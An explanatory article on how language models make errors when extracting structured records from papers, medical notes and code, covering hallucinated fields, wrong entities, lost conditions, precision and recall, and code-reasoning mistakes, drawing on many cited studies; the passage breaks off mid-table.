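# Invented reasoning in facts extracted by language models, and how people audit the extracted records

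## What is an extracted record, and when is it correct?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. Researchers, hospitals and companies use these models to turn the contents of documents into database rows, a task called information extraction. Each row is a record, made up of named fields, such as material and temperature, that the model fills in from one source. The source may be a journal article, a medical note or a piece of program code. Some records are wrong, and people estimate how many with an audit, in which they check a planned sample of records against the sources.

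People used to build such databases by hand, and many still do. Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Driving Datasets* that hand-built biomedical collections are expensive, run years behind the literature and leave out experimental conditions, such as whether a patient had eaten before taking a drug. Their system, Starling, searched 22.5 million papers and produced about 6.3 million records on six subjects, at an average cost of about $0.001 per record. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables for about €1,895.

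Hand-built databases also contain errors. Annotators working with Jones and colleagues checked a widely used list that labels molecules by whether they enter the brain. Where most of Starling's records for a molecule disagreed with its label, the annotators read the documents supporting those records and judged whether the label was wrong. They confirmed that at least 16.5% of the labels they could compare with Starling's records were wrong. Nobody can read six million records, so any claim about the quality of a model-built database depends on a sample and on what the people checking it mean by "correct".

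### From source to record

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, called the transition temperature. Suppose an article contains this sentence, which is invented but uses realistic values in kelvins: "MgB2 becomes superconducting at 39 K and YBa2Cu3O7 at 92 K." Turning this sentence into database rows takes several steps.

1. A person who knows the subject writes a schema, the list of fields to fill. Here the fields are the material, the transition temperature and the evidence, meaning the passage that supports the value. The schema also fixes the type of each value (text, a number, a choice from a list) and which fields a record must have.
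2. The same person writes a prompt, the instructions to the model. A typical instruction is to produce one record for each material and to leave a field empty where the article gives no value.
3. A program sends the prompt, the schema and the text of the article to the model, which returns records in a fixed notation.
4. The program compares the form of the reply with the schema and accepts it, rejects it or runs the model again.
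5. The program adds the accepted records to the database, ideally with the name of the article and the version of the model.

| Material | Transition temperature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MgB2 | 39 K | "MgB2 becomes superconducting at 39 K" |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 92 K | "and YBa2Cu3O7 at 92 K" |

Shakya, Samuels and colleagues (2026) used steps of this kind in *LitCurate* to build a database of how minerals deep in the Earth respond to pressure. Their software stores each reply with the schema version, the model's name, the time and the result of its format check, so a reader can trace any row back to the original PDF. The run started with 1,846 candidate papers and produced 1,334 records from 205 of them.

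The schema can come from the extraction system instead of a person. Starling first extracts from a few papers with no fixed fields, derives a common list of fields from the results, tests the list and then freezes it for the remaining papers. Without a frozen schema, hundreds of thousands of extractions could each use different field names. The schema also fixes some assumptions. For records on the brain, Starling assumes a healthy blood-brain barrier unless the paper describes a diseased one. The same record could therefore be correct under this schema but incomplete under a stricter one.

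A reply can match the required format and still contain false values. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) of the software company Cleanlab give the example of an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024. Their example record lists the total as 1530.50 and the date as February 31. A schema that requires only that each field contain text would accept both errors.

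Code can be a source too. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes a system in which a model reads the fix for a bug and writes a general rule from it. One fix concerns `create_singlethread_workqueue`, a function in the Linux kernel that sets up a queue for background tasks. The function can fail, in which case it returns NULL, a value that points to nothing. Code that uses the result without checking it may then crash. As a record with four fields, the fix looks like this:

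| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Cause | The code uses the function's return value without checking it |
| Trigger | The function fails and returns NULL |
| Fix | Check the return value before using it |
| Rationale | The check stops the program from following a pointer to nothing |

These fields resemble those in *CLEAR* (Yun, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), where a model read vulnerable code, its patch and the public description of the flaw, then extracted the entry point, the precondition, the root cause and the intent of the fix. The records in *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) instead consist of a symptom, a root cause and a resolution. The 1,457 records come from about 1,396 bug reports, because some reports describe more than one cause.

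A rationale is harder to check than a temperature. Karan et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, required a rationale to explain why developers made a change, not just describe what they changed. A model can copy "39 K" from an article, but it may have to compose a rationale itself because developers do not always write down their reasons.

### Four questions about correctness

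People who call a record correct may have any of four questions in mind:

- Is the value in the source?
- Does the value belong to the entity that the record names?
- Does the stated reasoning follow from the source?
- Is the source itself right?

The answers can differ for a single record. Suppose the schema for superconductors has one more field, in which the model justifies the value. The table shows four records that a model might produce, the last of them from an article that contains a misprint.

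| Record and justification | Value in source? | Right entity? | Reasoning follows? | Source right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MgB2, 39 K: "the article gives this value for MgB2" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 39 K: "the article gives this value for YBa2Cu3O7" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MgB2, 39 K: "the resistance fell to zero at 39 K in the authors' test" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MgB2, 93 K: "the article gives this value for MgB2" (misprint for 39 K) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

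A hallucination is content that the source does not support, although people often use the word for any false statement by a model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination, which is judged against the model's input and training data, from factuality, which is judged against the world. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but still a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps the same distinction, which lets a checker identify hallucinations using only the evidence that the model was supposed to use, without an outside authority on the facts.

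In extraction, the only evidence that counts is the source. If an article never mentions the transition temperature of MgB2 and the model supplies 39 K from its training, the record is hallucinated even though it is true. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), experts audited 600 fields that a model had filled with dementia assessment scores. In three of them, the model had entered a score although the medical note contained only the name of the assessment.

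The record that gives YBa2Cu3O7 a transition temperature of 39 K contains an association error, meaning that the value is in the source but the record attaches it to the wrong entity. Searching the article for "39 K" would not reveal the error. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) reports this mistake from the history of such a database.

The justification about resistance is invented reasoning, because the sentence mentions no resistance test. Invented reasoning can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports cases in which a model judging whether code was safe cited an operation that the code did not contain. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes an audit that graded labels and reasoning separately and found that they failed at very different rates. The error rate for values is therefore a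 poor guide to the error rate for justifications.

The misprint is a different problem because the record matches the article, so a person who compares only the two will find nothing wrong. Finding the error takes another paper or a new measurement, and checks on extracted records usually use neither. Jones and colleagues, for example, grade each record on five points: relevance to the task, the main value, the supporting passage, the remaining fields and the identity of the main entity. Starling keeps a record only if it passes on all five, and none of them concerns whether the paper is right.

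### Fields, records and documents

An accuracy of 98% can refer to fields or to whole records, and the difference is large. Take a schema of 12 fields, and a model that fills each field correctly 98% of the time. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the share of records with no error at all is

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 (12 times) = 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78.

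In this example, more than one record in five contains a mistake. The share of correct fields is realistic, since the audit in *Dementia-R1* found 589 of 600 fields (98.17%) correct.

Treating errors in different fields as independent is a simplification. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the general chance of a wholly correct record as q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ, where each q is the chance that a field is right given that all the earlier fields are right. With 20 fields and every q at 97%, the product is about 54%. When the fields influence one another, their individual accuracies only set limits on the share of wholly correct records. In the example with 12 fields, each 98% accurate, that share would be 98% if all the errors fell into the same records, and 1 − 12 × 0.02, or 76%, if no record had more than one error. The figure for independent errors is close to the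 bottom of that range.

Goh and Mueller measured both rates on four tasks. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-5, with one record per document. The last column is the field rate raised to the power of the number of fields.

| Task | Fields | Fields right | Documents wholly right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities in financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 70% | 69% |
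| Personal information | 56 | 97.9% | 46% | 30% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30% | 35% |
| Properties of data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 76% | 73% |

Personal information is the task with the best field rate, yet fewer than half of its documents are entirely correct. That share is still well above the 30% expected if errors were independent, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in a limited number of difficult documents. Blank fields probably also raise the field rate, because few documents contain all 56 kinds of personal information and a field that the model correctly leaves empty counts as right.

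An average over fields also hides how much the fields differ. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 models on papers about automating literature reviews. The best score for the year of publication was 97%. For the computational approach, where a paper can have several labels, the best score was 0.37, calculated as the number of labels that the model and the human annotators shared divided by the number that either had used. Zabaleta and Lin also ran one model through a whole review, from the first screening to the final records. The model filled every field correctly for 4 of the 33 papers that reached extraction.

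Which rate matters depends on how the records will be used. A researcher who plots a single field can use the rate for that field. Someone who relies on a drug, its dose and its route together needs the rate for whole records, since one wrong field can make the record useless or dangerous.

### Precision and recall

All the rates so far concern what the model produced. A database can also be wrong by omission, so evaluations usually report two measures:

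- precision = correct extracted records ÷ all extracted records
- recall = correct extracted records ÷ all the records that the sources should have yielded

Precision and recall both depend on what counts as correct. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) uses a strict rule that every required field must match in meaning and the record must point to the right paper. Other studies compute precision and recall for single fields, which gives higher figures when most errors are isolated fields in otherwise correct records.

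High precision does not imply high recall. In a test by Shakya and colleagues, a mineral physicist read 50 papers and listed the 220 records that a perfect extraction would contain. The model Qwen3.6 27B found 53.6% of them, about 118, and added only about 3 records that matched nothing on the list. If every matched record counts as correct, its precision was about 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol High found 95.5%, about 210, but added about 52 others, for a precision of about 80%. Qwen's accuracy on individual fields was 89.5%, but that figure covers only the matched records, so it does not account for the records Qwen missed.

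Precision and recall can also differ widely on a single field. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a model extracted details from old animal studies at the drug company Roche. It missed nothing when recording whether the animals had received an anaesthetic before blood collection (100% recall), but more than a quarter of the values it gave were wrong (73% precision). Zabaleta and Lin found the reverse for the results that papers report. Precision reached 92% in some configurations, but no model recovered more than 30% of the evidence that human annotators had marked.

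An audit that samples from the extracted records can measure only precision, because missed facts have no records to sample. An auditor who checked Qwen's output on the mineral papers would have found that nearly every record matched something in the source, but would not have learned that about 102 others were missing. Measuring recall requires someone to list the facts in the sources without relying on the model's output, as the mineral physicist did.

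## What do models get wrong when they turn text into records?

Many wrong records contain nothing invented. In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 12 versions of five extraction tools on 200 randomly chosen papers to find band gaps, the energies (in electronvolts, eV) that electrons need before they can carry current through a material. Two researchers read the same papers and found 220 band gaps. Ning and colleagues then sorted the tools' wrong records by type of error, allowing up to two types per record.

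| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| The value is in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| The material is in the paper, but the paper gives no band gap for it | 394 |
| The description of the material lacks a detail needed to identify it | 294 |
| The material or the value is not in the paper | 265 |
| The value has lost a qualifier, such as the "~" in "~1.45 eV" | 114 |
| The unit is wrong | 40 |
| Two or more materials have swapped values | 14 |

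Only about 17% of these labels concern content that is absent from the paper. The tools used models that are now old, so the counts are a poor guide to current error rates. The mix of errors also varies by model. In *ConstructCIE* (2026), which tested extraction from construction accident reports, hallucinations made up 87.4% of Llama 3.2 3B's errors under one extraction strategy and 28.8% under another. The share never exceeded 3.7% for the Qwen models.

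### Filling a field the source leaves blank

OpenSanctions publishes a database of people and companies that are under sanctions or otherwise of interest to investigators. It uses language models to extract names and details from press releases and enforcement notices. OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* shows a record in which the model made up a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship. In another example, the source article did not name the suspect, and the model created a record with a placeholder for the name, although it was prompted to leave out unnamed people. OpenSanctions gives no error rate. Its analysts review every extracted record before it enters the database, because a mistake could label the wrong person a risk.

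In *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4o hallucinated. They had it extract 38 attributes of each sensor, such as its manufacturer, battery type and warranty, from 20 papers on people's exposure to pollution and other environmental conditions. They instructed it to enter "N/A" where the paper gave no information. Two experts extracted the same attributes by hand, and the researchers counted a hallucination whenever the model gave a value where the experts had entered "N/A".

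The model missed 7 of the 36 sensors altogether. For the other 29, the median hallucination rate was 2.63%, or one attribute in 38. The mean was 3.54%:

39 invented values ÷ (29 sensors × 38 attributes) = 39 ÷ 1,102 ≈ 3.54%.

This denominator includes the fields that the papers did report, where a hallucination was impossible by definition. Papers seldom mention batteries or warranties, and the experts found values for only 289 of the 1,368 fields across all 36 sensors. That is about 8 filled fields and 30 blank ones per sensor. If the 29 sensors were typical, the rate among blank fields was

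39 ÷ (29 × 30) = 39 ÷ 870 ≈ 4.5%.

The two rates differ more when documents are more complete. Suppose the same model invented values for 4.5% of blank fields in papers that left only 8 of the 38 fields blank. Dividing by all 38 fields would give a rate of about 0.9%, although the model would be just as likely to fill any given blank. A third rate, the share of entered values that are invented, describes what someone browsing the finished database would see. If the model filled every field that the papers reported, about 233 across the 29 sensors, then the 39 invented values were roughly 14% of all the values it entered.

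The published figures conflict for one paper with four sensors. For each sensor, the 97% accuracy allows only one error in 38 fields, but the 10.53% hallucination rate implies four invented values. If the accuracy is right, the total number of invented values falls from 39 to at most 27, the mean hallucination rate to about 2.5%, and the rate among blank fields to about 3.1%.

Models invent content more often in some fields than in others. Han, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, had models combine the descriptions of a software flaw from four public databases into five fields. For 100 randomly chosen flaws, they compared each field with official records and counted it as hallucinated if any part of it was fabricated. The table shows the hallucination rates for GPT-4 with a plain prompt and with the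 team's method, which adds templates and other constraints to the prompts. The second column shows how often all four databases lacked the information, measured over their full collections.

| Field | Missing from all four databases | Hallucinated, plain prompt | Hallucinated, constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| Impact | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| Attack vector (how an attack works) | 9% | 12% | 6% |
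| Vulnerability type | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| Attacker type | 20% | 9% | 5% |

Missing information cannot fully explain the hallucinations, because the attacker type is the second most likely to be missing but the least likely to be hallucinated. Length may also matter, because a single fabricated detail was enough to fail a field. Entries for the attacker and vulnerability types average four or five words, while entries for the other three average eight to fourteen. The constrained method lowered hallucination rates for all five models tested, though all of them are now old.

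### Forms that require an answer

A schema can leave a model no correct way to report missing information. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, tells the model to fill any required field it cannot extract with the schema's default value or, if the field has a fixed list of choices, with the first choice, whatever the image shows.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models the same question about the same input and changed only the format of the answer. The inputs gave no basis for an answer. One set contained social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and the models had to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in free text, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, and in a form that required a value in every field. The table gives the share of answers that described reactions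 the model had not seen, for 6 of the 13 models.

| Model | Free text | Form with an option to abstain | Form that requires values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a form can cause fabrication, since its fabrication rate rose from 2% in free text to 100% with the form and nothing else changed. The evidence is weaker for the nine models with downloadable weights, because eight of them already fabricated in at least 82% of their free-text answers and the required fields could add little. Haiku's rate was 0%, but it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose, which a program expecting a record would treat as a failure.

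The option to abstain helped GPT-5.5 but did little for the smaller models. Usman also ran five of the smaller models with software that blocks any output that doesn't fit the form. The form permitted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, but none of the five abstained on the three fields about what people had said or felt, in 40 trials per model. When the form required a value, telling six models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of them, although that test had only 10 trials per model.

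Whether the model invented an answer also depended on the type of field. In a second set of inputs, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation. The mood field offered a fixed list of choices, while the quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available. All these inputs were artificial. Usman expects the same behaviour with medical records and code reviews but has not tested it.

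Software that enforces a schema can also reduce accuracy on ordinary documents. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions using the schema-enforcing modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that accuracy could fall even when the output was valid. The suggested reason is that a model without the constraint can skip a difficult part of the schema and still get the rest right.

A model can leave fewer fields empty and still get more records wrong. In *LLMStructBench* (2026), changing the prompt template eliminated missing values from the output of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Before the change, 4.8% of its faulty test cases had missing values. But the number of faulty cases rose from 666 to 733, and all 733 contained a wrong value.

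A model that is allowed to leave a field blank may do so even when the source contains the information. Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, had a small model extract the settings of computer simulations from physics papers. The model could mark a setting as not reported, and for every other setting it had to quote a supporting sentence. If a program could not find the quotation in the paper, it changed the answer to "not reported". An expert's review put the system's precision at 95.7% but its recall at only 67.3%, and its "not reported" answers were right at most 47% of the time. Sharma did not run a version without the "not reported" option, so the result does not separate the effect of the option from the effects of the quotation rule and the small model.

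Small models also do badly without such a safeguard. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters had a recall of at least 93% but a precision of only 15% to 43%, as expected from models that fill nearly every field. In *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model performed very poorly on legal passages chosen because they lacked the requested information, while the 70-billion-parameter version did much better. Larger models don't always fabricate less, though, since Usman found that Sonnet fabricated far more often than the smaller Haiku.

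### Training that rewards guessing

A possible reason why models guess even when they may abstain is the way developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

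while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer cost one point, the expected score would be *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and guessing would pay only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

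They also prove that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from a large body of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will produce some invalid ones. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof is less relevant to extraction, where the model is given the document and doesn't need to recall the fact.

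The scoring argument applies to extraction only if extraction is scored the same way. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues counted a correct "N/A" as a right answer, so a model that guessed instead would lose credit. A test that gave credit only for filled fields would reward guessing.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the scoring argument and adds another incentive. Developers often train models on human ratings of the models' answers, and raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Both works argue from theory and from the rules of existing benchmarks. Usman attributes the differences between the Claude models to training, but those models differ in other ways too. A direct test would be to train one model under two scoring rules and compare how often each version filled blank fields.

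### Wrong entities and lost conditions

The two most common errors in the band-gap test were recording a number that described another property and recording a material for which the paper gave no band gap. *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) gives an example of the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded 0.255 as the lattice constant of an alloy (the length of the repeating unit in its crystal), but the number was the size of a Burgers vector, which describes a defect in the crystal. The model identified the mistake in a later check, so it could distinguish the two quantities even though it had confused them during extraction.

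Other records have the right value but lack a condition. One paper in the band-gap test first limits its discussion to one magnetic phase of samarium nitride and later says that optical absorption measurements indicate a gap of about 0.7 eV. A complete record needs both the phase and the value, but no single sentence contains both. Of the 220 band gaps the researchers found, 70 had such details spread over several sentences. Two of the tools, ChemDataExtractor and BERT-PSIE, found none of the 70.

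Models can lose a condition even when it is close to the claim it limits. Han and colleagues describe a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. KVM mishandles a certain instruction, but only on some processor models and in some processor modes. GPT-4 read four descriptions of the flaw, each about a sentence long, and wrote only that KVM fails to handle the instruction. A security engineer could take this to mean that every processor is affected. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 included the processor modes but still left out the processor models.

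A model can miss a fact in a long paper because it never receives the passage that states it. Many systems split a paper into passages and give the model only those that a search program ranks as most relevant. Ning and colleagues tested the effect of length on a paper that states the band gap of zinc oxide in its 179th sentence. They began with about 10 sentences around the value and added five on each side at a time until they had the whole article, making 37 versions. The added text changed the search program's rankings, and irrelevant passages could push out the one with the band gap. That passage sometimes returned as the text grew further. The test used a single paper, and it concerns the search program more than the model.

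Models that read the whole article also make mistakes, but the cause is less certain. In *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell when it had to extract more than about 500 values from a single article. The paper's explanation is that the model had to look back across too many scattered numbers. But articles with that many values may also have more complicated tables, and the study did not vary the two separately.

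### Bounds and predictions stored as measurements

If a paper says that a material has a band gap of more than 5 eV, a record that gives it as 5 eV turns a lower limit into a measurement. Only 3 of the 220 band gaps were limits of this kind, and only ChemDataExtractor, which uses rules and no large language model, extracted any of them correctly. No tool correctly handled statements of change, such as a band gap that falls by 0.15 eV from 2.07 eV.

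Records can also lose the difference between a prediction and a measurement. Suppose an article says that calculations predict a transition temperature of 80 K for a new material. If the schema has fields only for the material and the temperature, the record will look the same as one for a measured value. The researchers who read the samarium nitride paper avoided this problem by recording the words "optical absorption measurements" along with the material.

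The likely cause is a numeric field with no place for "more than", "about" or "predicted", though Ning and colleagues did not test this by comparing schemas with and without such a place. *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists who study materials with neutrons, reports a prompt change made for a similar reason. After experts had reviewed facts from 33 papers, the new prompt required the model to keep temperature ranges whole and to name the subject of each value.

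### True facts that the document does not contain

Models also add what a knowledgeable reader would assume. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025) tested models on extracting the steps for making zeolites, porous minerals used as industrial catalysts. The models often included steps that the text only implied and the human annotators had deliberately left out. In the sensor study, by contrast, the experts accepted some values the model had inferred and changed the reference to match. Those values did not count as hallucinations, so a stricter rule could have produced a hallucination rate above 3.54%.

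Few studies count true but unsupported statements separately. *HALoGEN* (2025) comes close with summaries. The researchers examined 100 hallucinated statements by hand, set aside the ambiguous ones, and classed 17 as additions, or statements with information not in the source. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of these. Additions counted whether true or false, and the study does not report the split, so at most 17 were true.

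Knowledge from training could also override the document. If an article misprints the transition temperature of MgB2 as 93 K, a model that has learned the correct figure may write 39 K. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested this conflict in the opposite task, writing text from structured data. The data were true, deliberately false or fictional statements, based on local knowledge from the Czech Republic and Slovakia. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main judge model rated texts written from false data only 0.05 points lower than those written from true data. With a second judge model, the effect was three to four times larger but still small.

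Earlier experiments are harder to interpret. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some compared invented documents with a different set of factual ones, which may have been easier. Others rewrote passages to make them false, which could also change the sentence structure or move the evidence. Researchers have tested conflicts between a model's memory and the document, but their experiments do not yet show how often these conflicts corrupt extracted records.

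### Text copied from the prompt

Prompts often contain a worked example, which is a short text paired with its correct record. Suppose the example gives MgB2 a transition temperature of 39 K, and the next article mentions MgB2 without a temperature. A model might copy 39 K into the new record. The value would be true, but nobody could tell from the record whether it came from the example or the model's training.

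*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a related mistake in a system that extracted facts from practice consultations in which actors played the patients. The files included a header with the complaint from the actor's instructions, which did not always match what the patient said. The extraction model received the header along with the conversation, and some of the resulting lists of facts could not be repaired until the team removed the header. Because the header was part of the input rather than a worked example, the case shows only that stray text can contaminate a record. A developer could test directly for copying from a worked example by putting a fictional material and an implausible temperature in the example, then searching the finished database for both.

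## Why do models misread code?

Code often doesn't state the fact a model needs to extract, whereas an article about a superconductor usually gives the transition temperature, which the model can copy. For example, the function `create_singlethread_workqueue` from the earlier Linux record can return NULL, but the code that calls it may not show this. A reader has to know the function or look it up to see that a missing check is a bug.

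People interpret prose, whereas a machine has to parse and run a program without ambiguity, as Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*. A question about what a program does therefore usually has one right answer, given the whole program and its input. Working out that answer takes information that a single line seldom contains:

- the order in which statements run, and which of them run at all
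- the types of the variables, which decide, for example, what happens when a number grows too large
- aliases, meaning two names for the same piece of memory, where a change made through one name affects the other
- the behaviour of functions in other files

### A check that comes too late

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, put questions about code to an agent, a model that can search and open files. One question concerned a function in the language C that looks for a character in a string. Its loop begins like this:

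```
unsigned len = strlen(str);
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
```

C stores a string as a row of characters followed by a zero byte, the terminator. `strlen` counts the characters before the terminator, `str[i]` reads the character at position `i` (counting from 0), and `&&` means "and". The question was whether reading `str[i]` is safe.

In several runs the model answered that the test `i < len` keeps `i` inside the string. The loop contains that test, but C evaluates the left side of `&&` first, so the program reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with `len`.

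The string "abc" fills positions 0 to 3 including the terminator, so `len` is 3. Suppose the caller sets `start` to 5.

1. The loop sets `i` to 5.
2. The program reads `str[5]` to compare it with zero. The string ends at position 3, so this read is out of bounds.
3. If the byte there happens not to be zero, the program goes on to test whether 5 is less than 3 and stops the loop.

The test in the third step is correct but comes too late, because an out-of-bounds read may already have crashed the program. Writing the condition as `i < len && str[i] != 0` would fix the bug, since C skips the right side of `&&` when the left side is false.

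Sistla and colleagues describe the read as out of bounds whenever `start` is at least `len`, which is slightly too broad. If the string is "abc" and `start` is 3, the program reads the terminator, which belongs to the string, and the loop ends safely. The smallest unsafe value is 4.

In other runs the same agent noticed the order of the tests and answered correctly. A record built from one of the bad runs might wrongly say that the loop checks the bounds before it reads, even though the code it quotes as evidence, `i < len`, would be genuine.

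Other errors came from cases the model missed. A second function returns `x[index]` if `index < len` and otherwise returns 0, where `len` is the size of `x`. The model labeled this function safe. But if `index` is −1, the test succeeds and the program reads memory before the start of `x`. The model also missed that `x` might be NULL.

The third kind of error is an assumption about library code. Two versions of a program differed in one condition, where one called `has_value()` and the other called `IsEmpty()`. The model labeled the versions equivalent because, by convention, a thing has a value exactly when it is not empty. But these two functions are not guaranteed to follow that convention. For example, a variable can hold a value that is an empty string.

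These runs used Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, which are now old. The examples show how such errors arise but not how often.

### Which mistakes are common?

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, to find security flaws in real software and name the root cause of each. The researchers read 400 of the answers and sorted the faulty explanations into 12 types.

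| Area | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Focus | Analyses code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Code | Loses track of a value as it moves between variables, functions and objects |
| Code | Misjudges which lines can run, which branch the program takes or when a loop ends |
| Code | Misreads the logic within one function |
| Code | Misreads how functions, modules, threads or files interact |
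| Logic | Ignores evidence against its conclusion, such as an existing check |
| Logic | Takes a superficial feature of the code for the cause of the flaw |
| Logic | Starts from a wrong assumption, for example about a library or where data come from |
| Logic | Contradicts itself |
| Generation | Invents variables, function calls or dependencies |
| Generation | Builds a far-fetched attack from weak clues |
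| Generation | Repeats stock phrases that have no bearing on the argument |

GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 answers whose root cause did not match the reference. Its labels agreed fairly well with the human ones (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Errors about code and logic were the most common for every model. DeepSeek-V3 ignored evidence 109 times, and Grok-4 invented names and calls 21 times. Similarly, most wrong records in the band-gap test contained nothing invented.

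The types often occur together. A model that misidentifies which branch runs may then reason validly from that mistake to a wrong cause.

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) used shorter programs and stricter questions in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*. They gave 14 models 500 tasks, each with a C program and a property it should have, such as always finishing or never using memory outside its bounds. Half of the programs violated the property, according to formal verification tools. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified 92.0% of the programs that violated the property and 98.3% of those that didn't. Four models found fewer than half of the violations.

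In one run, the 14 models together missed 1,069 violations. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted these misses, including its own, by cause, and the researchers reviewed only some of the answers by hand.

| Why the model missed the violation | Share |
|---|---|
| It overlooked the input or path that triggers the problem | 44% |
| It noticed the problem but dismissed it | 27% |
| It made an error in logic or arithmetic | 19% |
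| It confused "can" with "must", as in "can finish" and "always finishes" | 8% |
| It barely analysed the program | 1% |

A model can lose track of the order of execution even in a simple program. In one of the programs, the function `f(n)` returns at once if `n` is below 3. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from `n`, calls itself with the new value and then calls an error function. The program starts with `f(4)`, which calls `f(3)`, which calls `f(2)`. `f(2)` returns at once, and `f(3)` then calls the error function. Ministral 3 8B answered that the program never reaches the error, as if the return from `f(2)` had ended the outer calls too.

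In another program, an instruction writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. The model Devstral 2 calculated both sizes correctly but classified the extra byte as acceptable because it would probably not crash the program. The task was to say whether any access goes out of bounds, and this one does. An extraction prompt that asks for "bugs" without defining the term can lead to the same disagreement about what counts.

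Violations were harder to find in longer programs. In programs with more than 100 lines, Claude Opus 4.7 found 82.8% of the violations and Mistral Large 3 found 12.5%, down from 50.2% across all programs. None of the programs exceeded 400 lines, and most real projects are much larger.

### Names and symbols as clues

Programmers choose names to help readers, and a model can rely on those names instead of following the code. Lu and colleagues tested this with 100 small programs from a public collection of known flaws. They renamed variables, inserted dead code (lines that have no effect on the result) and made other changes that preserved each program's behaviour. They left the lines containing the flaw unchanged. Two researchers checked every changed program, and every program had to compile.

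The score is F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model gets credit for a flaw only if it also names the right cause. The basic prompt contained only the code and its context, while the other prompt added a hint about the type of flaw.

| Model | Basic prompt, original code | Basic prompt, changed code | With hint, original code | With hint, changed code |
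|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
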